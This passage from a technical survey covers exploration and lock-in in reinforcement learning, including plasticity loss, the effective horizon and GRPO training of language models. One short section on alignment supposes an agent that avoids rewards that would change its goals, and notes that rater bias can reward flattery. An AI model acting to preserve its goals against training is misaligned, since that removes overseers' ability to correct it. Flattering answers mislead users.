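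In the first experiment, the agent collected 100 moves and then updated its networks 100,000 times on those moves alone. It then trained normally, with one update per move, but had still not recovered after almost a million new moves. The experiment shows that early training can do lasting damage, but not how often this happens, because no one would train a real agent this way.

The second experiment used a more realistic setting, nine updates per move, and the agent again performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its stored experience to an agent with fresh networks and the same settings. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had collected useful data but could not learn from it. The new agent also gathered its own experience, so the old data may not account for all of its success.

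This result suggested a simple remedy, which is to reset the last layers of the agent's networks to random numbers every so often while keeping its stored experience. On a set of simulated robot tasks, resets raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656 and raised the score of DrQ, a method that learns from images, from 569 to 762. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Results were much worse when the agent also discarded its stored experience.

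#### From primacy bias to loss of plasticity

Later researchers have largely moved away from early overfitting as the explanation. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) surveys work on a broader idea, that a network gradually loses its ability to fit new targets. Researchers measure this decline by training the current network and a freshly initialised one on the same new task and comparing their final errors.

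This work looks for causes that can be observed inside the network. Some units may stop responding to any input. The weights may grow so large that training becomes unstable. The network may also represent different states so similarly that its last layer cannot give them different values. These changes often occur together, and Klein and colleagues consider it unclear which are causes and which are symptoms.

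They think changing training data is the most likely underlying cause. A reinforcement learner's data changes whenever its policy does, and its targets change whenever its value estimates do. Frequent updates on the same data seem to make the problem worse but are probably not its main cause, because the problem also appears in agents that update at the normal rate.

One result counts against the original explanation, that the agent memorises its early samples. An agent overtrained on a few early samples could still match agents without heavy early training if the scale of its network's internal features was kept fixed. If memorisation were the whole problem, controlling the scale should not have been enough. Runaway values and weights probably caused much of the damage.

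#### Missing data or a failing network

An agent that cannot learn and an agent that never collects the right data both keep repeating a poor policy, so their behavior looks much the same. Two tests can tell them apart.

| Test | Agent locked in at Door A | Network that has lost plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Give the old data to a new learner | It also prefers Door A | It learns a better policy |
| Give better data to the old learner | It learns to prefer Door B | It improves little |

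Nikishin and colleagues ran the first of these tests in their second experiment, and Liu and Jing came close to the second by restoring exploration. A reset alone is harder to interpret because it restores the network's ability to learn, but Klein and colleagues also cite evidence that it changes which actions the agent overestimates, and so leads it to explore new places.

A method called plasticity injection avoids part of this difficulty. It freezes the network's last layers and adds new, trainable ones without changing the outputs at that moment, so the agent's behaviour is the same immediately before and after. If performance then improves substantially, the old network was limiting the agent's performance.

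The two failures can also reinforce each other. An agent with a damaged network acts badly and collects poor data, which makes it less likely to recover. Klein and colleagues note that the loss of distinct representations may be worse in sparse-reward games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent that has spent most of its training at Door A might then learn little from the first time it crosses the ledge.

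### Which rewards shape an agent's values

Only rewards an agent has received can change it, and some researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, draw a broader conclusion from this. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake. Reward strengthens the computations in the network that led to it. If a robot gets a reward for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever made it recognise trash, look for it and put it away, but this does not necessarily make the robot want the reward itself.

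On this view, what an agent comes to value depends on the rewards it received in training and what it was doing when it received them. A reward it never found has not reinforced any behavior. The agent at Door A has learned from the +0.2 but not from the +1 rewards behind the other doors, even though they are part of the same reward function.

The main objection is that an agent may explore thoroughly, and if it also tries ways to obtain reward without doing the task, training strengthens those as well. In the extreme case of tabular Q-learning, if the conditions of the convergence theorem hold, the final values depend only on the environment and the reward function, not on the order in which the agent found the rewards. The forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* records a related objection that the writer Gwern made to Turner, that reward is the target for a broad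 range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

One reply is that a capable agent may deliberately choose what to explore. A person can decline an addictive drug they have never tried because they foresee that it would change what they want. An agent that could predict the effects of its own training might likewise avoid rewards that would change its goals.

Selective exploration can preserve an agent's goal only if the agent can avoid the situations where the reward favours something other than the intended task. If human raters give slightly higher scores to flattering answers, the agent encounters this bias throughout its ordinary training, and the reward favours flattery even without unusual exploration.

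## When the starting policy's values point the right way

In the worst case, the number of attempts an agent needs when exploring at random grows exponentially with the length of the task. But PPO and DQN learn many games well while exploring largely at random, so random play must provide useful information in those games.

Before an agent has learned anything, its policy is close to uniform random. The random-policy value of an action is the agent's expected return if it takes that action and then plays at random. If the action with the highest random-policy value is also the one a perfect player would choose, the agent can learn to play well just by measuring the returns from random play.

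### 155 environments with complete tables

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how often this happens. They needed a full table of states and moves for each environment, but for many standard test environments nobody knew even the number of states. They built tables for 155 environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from levels of the Procgen video games, and 33 from MiniGrid's small grid puzzles. All are deterministic, with episodes of 10 to 200 moves. The public release, *BRIDGE* (2023), includes the tables.

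They trained PPO for five million moves in each environment and compared the results with the random-policy values.

| Acting greedily on random-policy values | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77 per cent of the environments where the random-policy values pointed the right way, and 29 per cent of the others.

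The property is less surprising in some of these environments than in others. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it always holds in a deterministic, undiscounted environment where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. An action's value under the random policy is then the probability that random play reaches the goal after that action, which is above zero exactly when the goal is still reachable. All 33 MiniGrid puzzles are of this kind. Of the other 122 environments, 71 (58 per cent) have the property.

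The theorem also narrows down the possible causes of an exploration trap. In a deterministic world with a single kind of goal and no penalties, random play may almost never find the reward, but its true value for a useless action is never higher than for a useful one. A useless action can have the higher value only if there are rewards of different sizes, penalties or a discount, and the three-door world has all three.

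### Greedy Over Random Policy

Laidlaw and colleagues built a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), on this property. It has two settings, a number of actions $k$ and a number of repetitions $m$.

1. From the starting state, GORP tries every possible sequence of $k$ actions.
2. After each sequence it plays at random to the end of the episode. It does this $m$ times and averages the returns.
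3. It takes the sequence with the highest average and permanently adopts that sequence's first action.
4. It repeats the procedure from the state this action leads to, until it has fixed an action for every move of the episode.

With $k = 1$, GORP estimates the random-policy values and takes the action with the highest estimate. A larger $k$ lets it look further ahead before it relies on random play.

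If there are $A$ actions and an episode lasts $T$ moves, each round tries $A^k$ sequences $m$ times, and each trial takes up to $T$ moves. There are $T$ rounds, so the total is

$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{H}, \quad \text{where } H = k + \log_A m.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ with which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With three actions, a lookahead of 2 and 81 repetitions give $H = 2 + 4 = 6$, since $81 = 3^4$. The worst case for any method is about $T A^T/2$ moves, so a task is far easier than the worst case when its effective horizon is much shorter than the episode.

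Both parts of $H$ matter, because an agent can fail even when the random policy's values rank the actions correctly. In a task where only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, the best first action has the highest value under the random policy, but that value is only $1/A^{T-1}$. GORP needs so many repetitions to detect the difference that $H$ is about $T$.

If every correct action earns a reward, the effective horizon is equally short whether the rewards arrive immediately or all together at the end, and it barely depends on the length of the episode. GORP uses the whole return of each random continuation, so it doesn't have to wait for reward to propagate back one step at a time. Delay alone therefore need not make a task hard. A task becomes hard when delay is combined with one-step updates, or when random play almost never reaches the reward.

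The first 50 moves of the Atari game *Freeway* allow three actions each and have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about $10^{25}$ moves, while the formula for GORP gives roughly 180 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million moves.

### How well the measure predicts learning

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several theoretical measures with the number of moves that PPO and DQN needed. The correlations below compare rankings, so 1 would mean that a measure ranked the environments correctly by difficulty. They cover only environments that the algorithm solved. The last column gives the factor by which the typical prediction for PPO was wrong.

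| Predictor | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error factor, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |
| The other deep algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

The planning window is the number of moves ahead an agent has to consider if it ignores all later rewards. The effective horizon predicted how the environments ranked in one deep learning algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results did. It also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed at all in 86 per cent of environments.

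The measure was less accurate at predicting the effect of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. Across 77 modified MiniGrid puzzles, the correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the planning window was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.70. Standard shaping cannot correct a false ranking of actions, because it shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount under any policy. It can therefore reduce the number of repetitions GORP needs, but not the lookahead.

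The effective horizon has two larger limits. Calculating it requires a full table of the environment, so it is more useful for explaining results than for guiding practice. It also ignores generalisation, the ability of a neural network to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Full-length Atari games are too large to tabulate, but GORP can still play them. In deterministic versions of seven games, it beat both PPO and DQN in two and one of them in three more.

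### When outcomes are random

GORP stores a fixed list of actions, so it fails when the same action can lead to different states. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) replaced GORP's averages with predictions from a neural network and named the new method SQIRL ("shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning").

To learn the first move, SQIRL collects $m$ episodes of random play and trains a network to predict the return that follows each action at move $k$. This gives estimates of the random policy's values, even for states the agent may never see twice. Working backward through the $k-1$ earlier moves, SQIRL then trains the network on the reward plus the highest predicted value in the next state, as Q-learning does. The agent fixes its policy for the first move and learns the second in the same way, using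 new episodes that follow this policy for one move and then continue at random.

The error that SQIRL can tolerate depends on the gap $\Delta_k$, the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best in any state after $k-1$ steps of this backward correction. For random outcomes, the effective horizon becomes the smallest value, over all suitable $k$, of

$$k + \log_A\frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}.$$

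Halving the gap multiplies the data the agent needs by four.

The experiments used the same 155 environments with "sticky" actions, meaning each move had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on random-policy values still earned at least 95 per cent of the best possible return. Each algorithm had five million moves per environment.

| Algorithm | Environments solved | Share |
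|---|---|---|
| PPO | 96 | 62% |
| DQN | 76 | 49% |
| SQIRL | 69 | 45% |
| GORP | 26 | 17% |

SQIRL succeeded in 85 per cent of the cases where both PPO and DQN succeeded, and in none of the cases where both failed. The amount of experience it needed correlated more strongly with PPO's (0.83) and DQN's (0.56) than theirs did with each other (0.48).

This is good evidence that the same features make an environment easy for PPO, DQN and SQIRL, but weaker evidence that PPO and DQN work the way SQIRL does, because both change how they explore as they learn. Laidlaw and colleagues also searched for the best $k$ and $m$ separately in each environment, and they present SQIRL as a tool for understanding the other two algorithms rather than as a competing algorithm.

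### The three doors

In the three-door world, the random policy's values rank the doors in the reverse of the correct order. Under optimal play, B is worth 0.96, C 0.90 and A 0.19. Under random play, before discounting, A is worth 0.2, C about 0.07 and B −0.875.

The next table shows how this changes with lookahead. In each row, the agent chooses the first $k$ actions, including the door, as well as possible and then acts at random. Discounting lowers most of the figures slightly but does not change the order in any row.

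| Lookahead $k$ | Door A | Door B | Door C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.875 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.75 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 |

All three comparisons become correct at $k = 5$. Door C overtakes Door A because the agent has already taken four of the ten forward steps, so random play is more likely to finish the rest. Door B overtakes both because five actions are enough to open the door and cross the whole ledge.

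For Door B, a lookahead of five therefore means trying all 16 sequences of moves on the ledge, one of which succeeds. Random play also succeeds on average once in 16 entries, so the systematic search saves little, and each extra cell on the ledge doubles the work for both.

The sizes of the rewards matter as much as the layout. If a fall gave zero instead of −1, Door B would overtake the other two at $k = 3$. If Door A's reward were 0.05 instead of 0.2, even a random player would rank Door C above Door A.

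DeepSea shows the same effect on a larger scale. At a depth of 20, each step towards the treasure carries a penalty of 0.0005, and after a correct first move, random play reaches the treasure about two times in a million. The random policy's values therefore favour turning away. The treasure outweighs the penalties only when the agent looks ahead 13 steps, at which point random play has a 1 in 128 chance of finishing the route. The agent then needs about 128 repetitions to observe the reward. Since $128 = 2^7$, the effective horizon is about $13 + 7 = 20$, the full length of the task.

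The random-policy values matter most for an on-policy learner, because its early estimates approach the values in the first row of the table. A Q-learner's updates gradually have the same effect as the lookahead, but only along routes it visits.

### Conditions on the layout alone

An older explanation for why random exploration succeeds does not involve rewards. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* considers an agent that first acts purely at random, then stops exploring and follows its learned Q-values. The paper gives two conditions under which this agent needs only a polynomial amount of experience. First, an endless random walk must not spend an exponentially small share of its time in any state. Second, the environment must not have a bottleneck so narrow that the walk almost never crosses between the large regions on either side.

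The first condition always holds if each action that leads from one state to another has a counterpart that leads back with the same probability. Random play then amounts to a walk on an undirected graph. Most grid worlds have this symmetry, and so does Taxi, a task in which a driver on a 5-by-5 grid picks up and delivers a passenger.

The paper extends the argument to the Atari game *Pong*, which DQN learns easily. It describes the game only by the angle at which the ball last arrived and leaves out the ball's speed, so the extended argument is an intuition rather than a proof.

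A chain where one of two actions sends the agent back to the start fails the first condition, because a random walk spends half as much time in each cell as in the one before it. The paper compares *Montezuma's Revenge* to this chain because a death returns the character to an earlier point. *Pong* also restarts, but from points spread more evenly over the game.

The covering length measures how long a random agent takes to visit everything. In the three-door world, the corridor also extends behind the entrance to Door C. To try an action 29 cells back, the agent has to open Door C and then step backward 29 times in a row, which happens about once in 1.6 billion episodes. The covering length is enormous as a result, even though there is nothing to find there. This helps explain why the covering length predicted PPO's results so poorly on the 155 environments.

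### The myopic exploration gap

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* takes rewards into account and comes closest to a formal description of Door A. It studies how easily an agent can discover that a better policy exists while following a mediocre one with some random actions mixed in.

Suppose the agent's current estimates $f$ lead to the greedy policy $\pi_f$. For a table of values, the myopic exploration gap is

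$$\alpha(f) = \sup_{\pi',\,c \ge 1} \frac{V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi_f}}{\sqrt{c}}.$$

Here $V$ is the expected return from the start, $\pi'$ is any alternative policy, and $c$ measures how poorly exploration covers the two policies. At each step of the episode, the exploring agent must take every action in every state at least $1/c$ times as often as either policy would. A large improvement helps little if the agent almost never visits the states that would reveal it. The number of episodes the agent spends on poor policies grows in proportion to $1/\alpha^2$.

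The paper illustrates this with three versions of a grid in which the agent needs 13 moves to reach a goal. All three have the same layout and the same best policy.

In the first version, only the goal gives a reward, and the gap shrinks exponentially with the length of the route. In the second, there are small rewards along the route. A poor policy then always misses a nearby reward, so the gap depends on the distance between rewards instead of the distance to the goal. With four actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a small reward every three moves, $1/\alpha^2$ is at most about 43 million, compared with roughly $3 \times 10^{21}$ for the first version.

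In the third version, the breadcrumbs lead into the wrong corner. The gap is fairly large until the agent learns to collect all the breadcrumbs, and then it becomes exponentially small. The agent learns quickly at first and then gets stuck, which is the pattern of an exploration trap.

For an agent that prefers Door A, the gap depends on what it has already learned about the ledge. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent whose estimates favour the correct move in every cell of the ledge crosses it about once in 37 episodes, while one whose estimates favour the wrong move in every cell crosses it about once in 4.8 million. For Door B alone, $1/\alpha^2$ is 130,000 times as large for the second agent, although both agents currently collect the same +0.2.

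The guarantee covers agents that keep $\varepsilon$ fixed and refit their estimates to all their past data after every episode. It also assumes that no reward is negative and that the agent's value function can represent the correct values. Under this guarantee, a task counts as easy if its rewards are well placed or if the choice of action hardly affects the next state. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the resulting bounds impractical and often too loose to be informative. The gap is more useful for explaining why rewards can help or mislead than for estimating training times.

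### Starting from a language model

GORP can play out its episodes with any policy, and a better starting policy can shorten the effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 of their environments, some learned from human players and some from similar levels. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how much pretraining helped, and that none of the four older measures did.

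Large language models are a much stronger example of a helpful starting policy. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A uniform random policy over tens of thousands of tokens would practically never produce a sentence, let alone a proof, but a model already trained on large amounts of text will often solve a school mathematics problem on the first attempt.

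Developers then train such models further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual reward as 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the answer gets no separate reward. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) calls this signal clear but sparse.

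This is formally a deterministic task with a single goal. The model gives every token a nonzero probability, so the theorem about goals applies. Under the starting model, a continuation has positive value exactly when it can still lead to the right answer. There is no intermediate +0.2 reward to draw the model away from the goal, but the task is difficult because the model so rarely reaches the right answer.

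#### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a variant of PPO. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question. If answer $i$ receives the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

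If all the answers fail, every reward and the mean are 0, so the numerator is zero for every answer and the group contributes nothing to the update. (In practice, programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The same is true of a group in which every answer succeeds. Some versions add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which can still change the weights but contains no information about how to solve the problem.

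If one of 16 answers succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect when it occurs. The next table shows how often a group of 16 contains both a success and a failure.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups that give a signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% |

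#### Credit for the whole answer

In the basic method, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. After one success, training raises the probability of the first token as directly as that of the last, even in a reasoning chain of 5,000 tokens, because value does not have to travel back through the answer one token at a time.

This credit is crude. If a model makes an error, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the error along with the correction, while good steps in a failed answer become less likely. These mistakes tend to average out over many answers, but that takes more data. One alternative, which *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) lists among recent approaches, is a reward model that also grades the intermediate steps. These grades can guide the model towards correct answers, or mislead it if the reward model gives high grades to steps that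 only look convincing.

Like replay, whole-answer credit does not help before the first success. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training gives it 16,000 attempts, it has a 1.6 per cent chance of succeeding even once.

#### How training narrows a model's answers

Suppose a model picks among three methods for a type of problem. It picks method A 50 per cent of the time and method B 30 per cent, and both always give the right answer. It picks method C the other 20 per cent of the time, and C always fails. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.8. Under standard softmax policy gradient, the average update to each method's logit is the learning rate times the method's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Before multiplying by the learning rate, that gives +0.10 for A, +0.06 for B and −0.16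 for C.

The model becomes more likely to use method A relative to method B, although they are equally good, because it tries A more often. If some harder problem can be solved only with method B, the model may now be less likely to solve it. The effect weakens as method C disappears and the average reward approaches 1, but by then the model has already shifted toward method A.

### Does the training find new solutions?

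Researchers look for this narrowing with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts gives the right answer. It measures reliability when $k = 1$ and how many problems the model can solve at all when $k$ is large.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training on several sets of math problems. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the original models consistently overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds.

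An invented example shows how this can happen. The original model can solve 80 of 100 problems, each with a 2 per cent chance per attempt. The trained model can solve 50 of those 80, each with a 90 per cent chance per attempt, but can no longer solve the other 30.

| Attempts $k$ | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 45% |
| 10 | 15% | 50% |
| 50 | 51% | 50% |
| 200 | 79% | 50% |

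On this reading, training mostly makes the model more reliable at what it could already do, and some rarer solutions disappear. *Thinking Sparks!* cites a 2026 study by Morris and colleagues that similarly suggests such training may work more by activating or rearranging existing abilities than by adding substantial new knowledge.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k is the wrong measure because it gives full credit for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses will include the right one about 63 per cent of the time. The paper therefore uses a measure it calls CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, training helped at every value of $k$, and the improvement appeared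 early.

The two findings are compatible. If many of the original model's late successes were lucky guesses, training could remove them while raising the number of sound solutions. The objection is weaker for tasks where guesses rarely succeed, such as writing a program that must pass many tests. The stricter measure also has a weakness, since it requires a person or program to judge a very large number of arguments, and errors in those judgments affect the result.

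Neither measure settles whether the solutions are new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is impossible for the original model. If training raises the chance of a sound solution from one in a million to one in ten, the trained model will do better at any practical $k$. Whether training has then created a new ability or activated an old one is partly a matter of definition.

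When a model fails every attempt at a problem, that problem's groups give no training signal, so any improvement on it has to come from training on other problems. A model that learns to check its work on easy problems may begin to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then reinforce those successes. The easier problems would then serve as breadcrumbs leading to the harder ones. If the skills do not transfer, or if training on the easy problems reinforces a method that fails on the hard ones, the model becomes very reliable on the problems it could already solve and makes no progress on the rest.

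A direct test would take problems that the original model fails in all of, say, 100,000 attempts, leave them out of training, and then check the trained model's answers and reasoning on them. If the trained model produced sound solutions in 1 per cent of attempts, training would have raised the chance of success by a factor of several hundred or more. Pass@k curves that stop at a few hundred attempts cannot show this, because a problem that the original model solves once in 100,000 attempts looks the same on them as one that it would practically never solve.

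## Directed exploration and the limits set by permanent mistakes

An agent can also choose deliberately where to gather experience. Some methods make unfamiliar actions look attractive, which undoes lock-in. Others change where random actions lead, or return the agent to the edge of the region it knows before it explores at random. Nearly all of these methods rely on the agent being able to start over after every mistake.

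### Optimistic estimates

An agent whose estimates start at zero stays with Door A because no other action has a higher estimate. The simplest remedy is to start every estimate at the highest possible value, which is 1 in the three-door world because no return there can exceed 1. Suppose also that the learning rate is 1 and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

The first trip through Door A lowers its estimate to 0.99, because the table still holds a 1 for the next cell. The agent now prefers the two doors it has not tried. Further trips would lower Door A's estimate to 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and then 0.95. Door B's estimate also starts too high, but when outcomes are fixed it never drops below its correct value of 0.96. The agent therefore goes through Door A at most five times and never learns that it is worth only 0.19, which would take a sixth trip.

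With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 23 visits. An agent with that learning rate, zero initial values and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ took about 1,050 episodes to correct the same preference. With optimism, the agent favours what it has visited least, which reverses the third premise.

Optimism also causes falls on the ledge. The estimated value of stepping off is 1 until the agent tries it, so the agent eventually falls once from each of the four cells. A Q-learner with zero initial values can fall fewer times.

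A penalty for every move also makes initial values of zero optimistic. Koenig and Simmons (1992) proved in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning Applied to Finding Shortest Paths* that, with a penalty of 1 per move, Q-learning reaches a goal in a number of moves at most proportional to $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of states, rather than the exponential number in Whitehead's analysis. The proof assumes that each action has a fixed outcome in each state and that every state can be reached from every other.

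No method that starts without knowledge of the environment can improve on the cubic worst case. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons give an example in which each state has one move forward and a separate move back to every earlier state. An unlucky agent that tries all the backward moves first may need $(n^3-n)/6$ moves, or 166,650 with 100 states.

In other layouts, an agent that remembers a map can need far fewer moves than a plain Q-learner, because it can take the shortest known route to the next untried action instead of wandering through places it has already explored. In one layout with 101 states, the Q-learner can need at least 62,475 moves, while the agent with the map needs at most 3,974.

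When episodes can end in several ways, step penalties can change which ending is best. In the three-door world, ignoring discounting, a penalty above 0.16 per move would make Door A better than Door C, because reaching Door C takes five more moves. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied this choice of reward for robots near traps such as staircases, where arriving safely usually matters more than arriving quickly.

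#### Easy reward, hard reward

Lim and DeJong, in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, tested optimism on a task much like the choice between Door A and a better door. The task is a chain of states with a reward of 1 at one end and 10 at the other. At each step, only one action leads towards the larger reward, and it works 80 per cent of the time. Any other action leads towards the smaller reward and works 99 per cent of the time.

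Epsilon-greedy learners with low initial values quickly settled on the smaller reward and took an extremely long time to leave it. A learner that acted purely at random did better, since it could not get stuck. Optimistic learners were faster by a factor that grew exponentially with the chain's length. The optimistic learners differed from the stuck ones mainly in their starting estimates, so the result is strong evidence for lock-in.

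Random outcomes weaken the guarantee, because the hot stove effect can still drive a greedy agent away from a good action. Lim and DeJong prove that, after any single update, no estimate is likely to be more than $\epsilon$ too low if the estimates start high enough and the learning rate satisfies

$$\alpha \le \frac{2\,\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}{V_{\max}^2 \ln(2/\delta)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. With rewards of up to 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the learning rate could be no higher than about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, which would make learning too slow to be practical. Their experiments used 0.05, so the evidence that optimism works in practice comes from those experiments. They also believed, but could not prove, that optimistic Q-learning finds a good policy in polynomial time.

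### Bonuses for novelty

Optimism is hard to maintain in a neural network, because training on zero rewards lowers all its estimates. Many deep learning methods therefore give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A typical bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ for a state the agent has visited $n$ times.

Suppose an agent has settled on Door A, which it values at 0.19, and adds $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ to its estimate for a door it has tried $n$ times. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus for Door B stays above 0.19 for the first 27 tries. A Q-learner needs about eight visits to propagate the +1 reward from the ledge back to the hall, so the bonus lasts long enough. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus is below 0.19 after one try, and the agent returns to Door A.

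Exploration bonuses undermine the first and third premises, because they even out the agent's visits and gradually weaken its early preferences. They don't remove the second, because a bonus deep in the corridor still has to propagate back to the hall like any other reward.

Counting fails when the agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice. Random network distillation (RND) replaces the count with a prediction error. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits. The second network's error is large on unfamiliar states, and the agent receives this error as its bonus.

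NovelD, a 2021 method, uses the same error, $\nu$, but rewards the agent for crossing from familiar territory into unfamiliar territory. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the bonus is

$$\max\big[\nu(s') - c\,\nu(s),\,0\big]$$

if this is the agent's first visit to $s'$ in the episode, and zero otherwise. With $c = 0.5$, moving from a state with novelty 0.1 to one with novelty 1 earns 0.95. Moving between two states with novelty 1 earns 0.5, and going back to the familiar state earns nothing.

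E3B, published in 2022, measures novelty within the current episode only. A network converts each state into a list of features $\phi(s)$, trained to keep the information that reveals which action the agent took between one state and the next. The bonus is

$$b(s_t) = \phi(s_t)^{\top} C^{-1} \phi(s_t), \qquad C = \lambda I + \sum_{i<t} \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^{\top}.$$

The matrix $C$ records which combinations of features have already occurred in the episode, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the bonus finite at the start. If every state had its own feature, the bonus would be $1/(n+\lambda)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier visits in the episode. E3B therefore extends counting to states that are similar but not identical.

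#### Noise and novel dead ends

A bonus can attract an agent to things that are unpredictable but useless. In the standard example, a maze contains a television that shows random pictures. Every picture is new, so a novelty bonus may never run out, and the agent stays in front of the screen. E3B's features should filter out most of this noise unless the agent can control the television, for example with a remote control. In that case, the pictures help to reveal the agent's actions, and the problem can return.

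Unfamiliar states inside a dead end can also attract the agent, and they probably attracted the count-based learners in the bridge game. The attraction may last much longer if each fall looks different.

A bonus also changes the agent's objective. Unless the bonus fades, the best policy for reward plus bonus may differ from the best policy for reward alone.

### Keeping to a direction

An agent can also get further, without measuring novelty, by changing direction less often. Suppose an agent in the corridor behind Door C picks a direction at random and keeps to it for ten moves before choosing again. It reaches the reward if it first chooses forward, or if it chooses backward and then forward twice. The chance is $1/2 + 1/8$, or about 63 per cent, compared with 7 per cent when it chooses again at every move.

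*Locally Persistent Exploration in Continuous Control Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for robots, whose actions can vary continuously. Its method, PolyRL, is based on a physics model of stiff polymer chains. Each random action points in nearly the same direction as the one before, and the similarity between two actions fades as $e^{-k/L}$, where $k$ is the number of actions between them and $L$ is the persistence.

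For an idealised walk of this kind, a persistence of 20 makes the typical distance covered about 6.3 times as large, so getting 100 cells away takes around 250 moves instead of 10,000. The agent also monitors how far its recent states have spread out. If they stop spreading at the expected rate, it takes an action from its learned policy before starting a new random chain.

This attacks only the first premise, and only where similar actions keep having similar effects, so it would not help in DeepSea.

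### Returning before exploring

Uber's researchers argued that novelty bonuses have two further weaknesses, which they called detachment and derailment.

Detachment occurs when an agent loses track of a promising frontier. In their example, an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, then happens to enter the eastern one and explores all of it. The bonus near the start of the western maze has run out, so nothing draws the agent back to the unexplored half, and its neural network may have forgotten the way. A bonus that restarts every episode, such as E3B's, prevents the bonus from running out permanently but does not prevent the forgetting.

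Derailment means failing to return to a place the agent still remembers. Suppose a frontier is 100 precise moves away in an Atari game with 18 actions. An agent that knows every move but explores with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ completes the route about once in 20,000 attempts. Random actions would help the agent explore once it reached the frontier, but they usually prevent it from getting there.

Go-Explore, the method Uber's researchers proposed in 2019, separates the two stages. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, together with a route to each, and repeats a simple loop:

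1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring those that seem promising, such as rarely visited ones.
2. Return there without any random actions.
3. Explore from there at random.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with any better routes to old ones.

In the version without game-specific knowledge, a "place" is a screen image shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels with only a few shades of grey. Similar screens therefore count as the same place, which keeps the archive manageable. Every place always has some chance of being selected, so the method never abandons a frontier completely. The simplest way to return to a place is to restore a saved state of the simulator.

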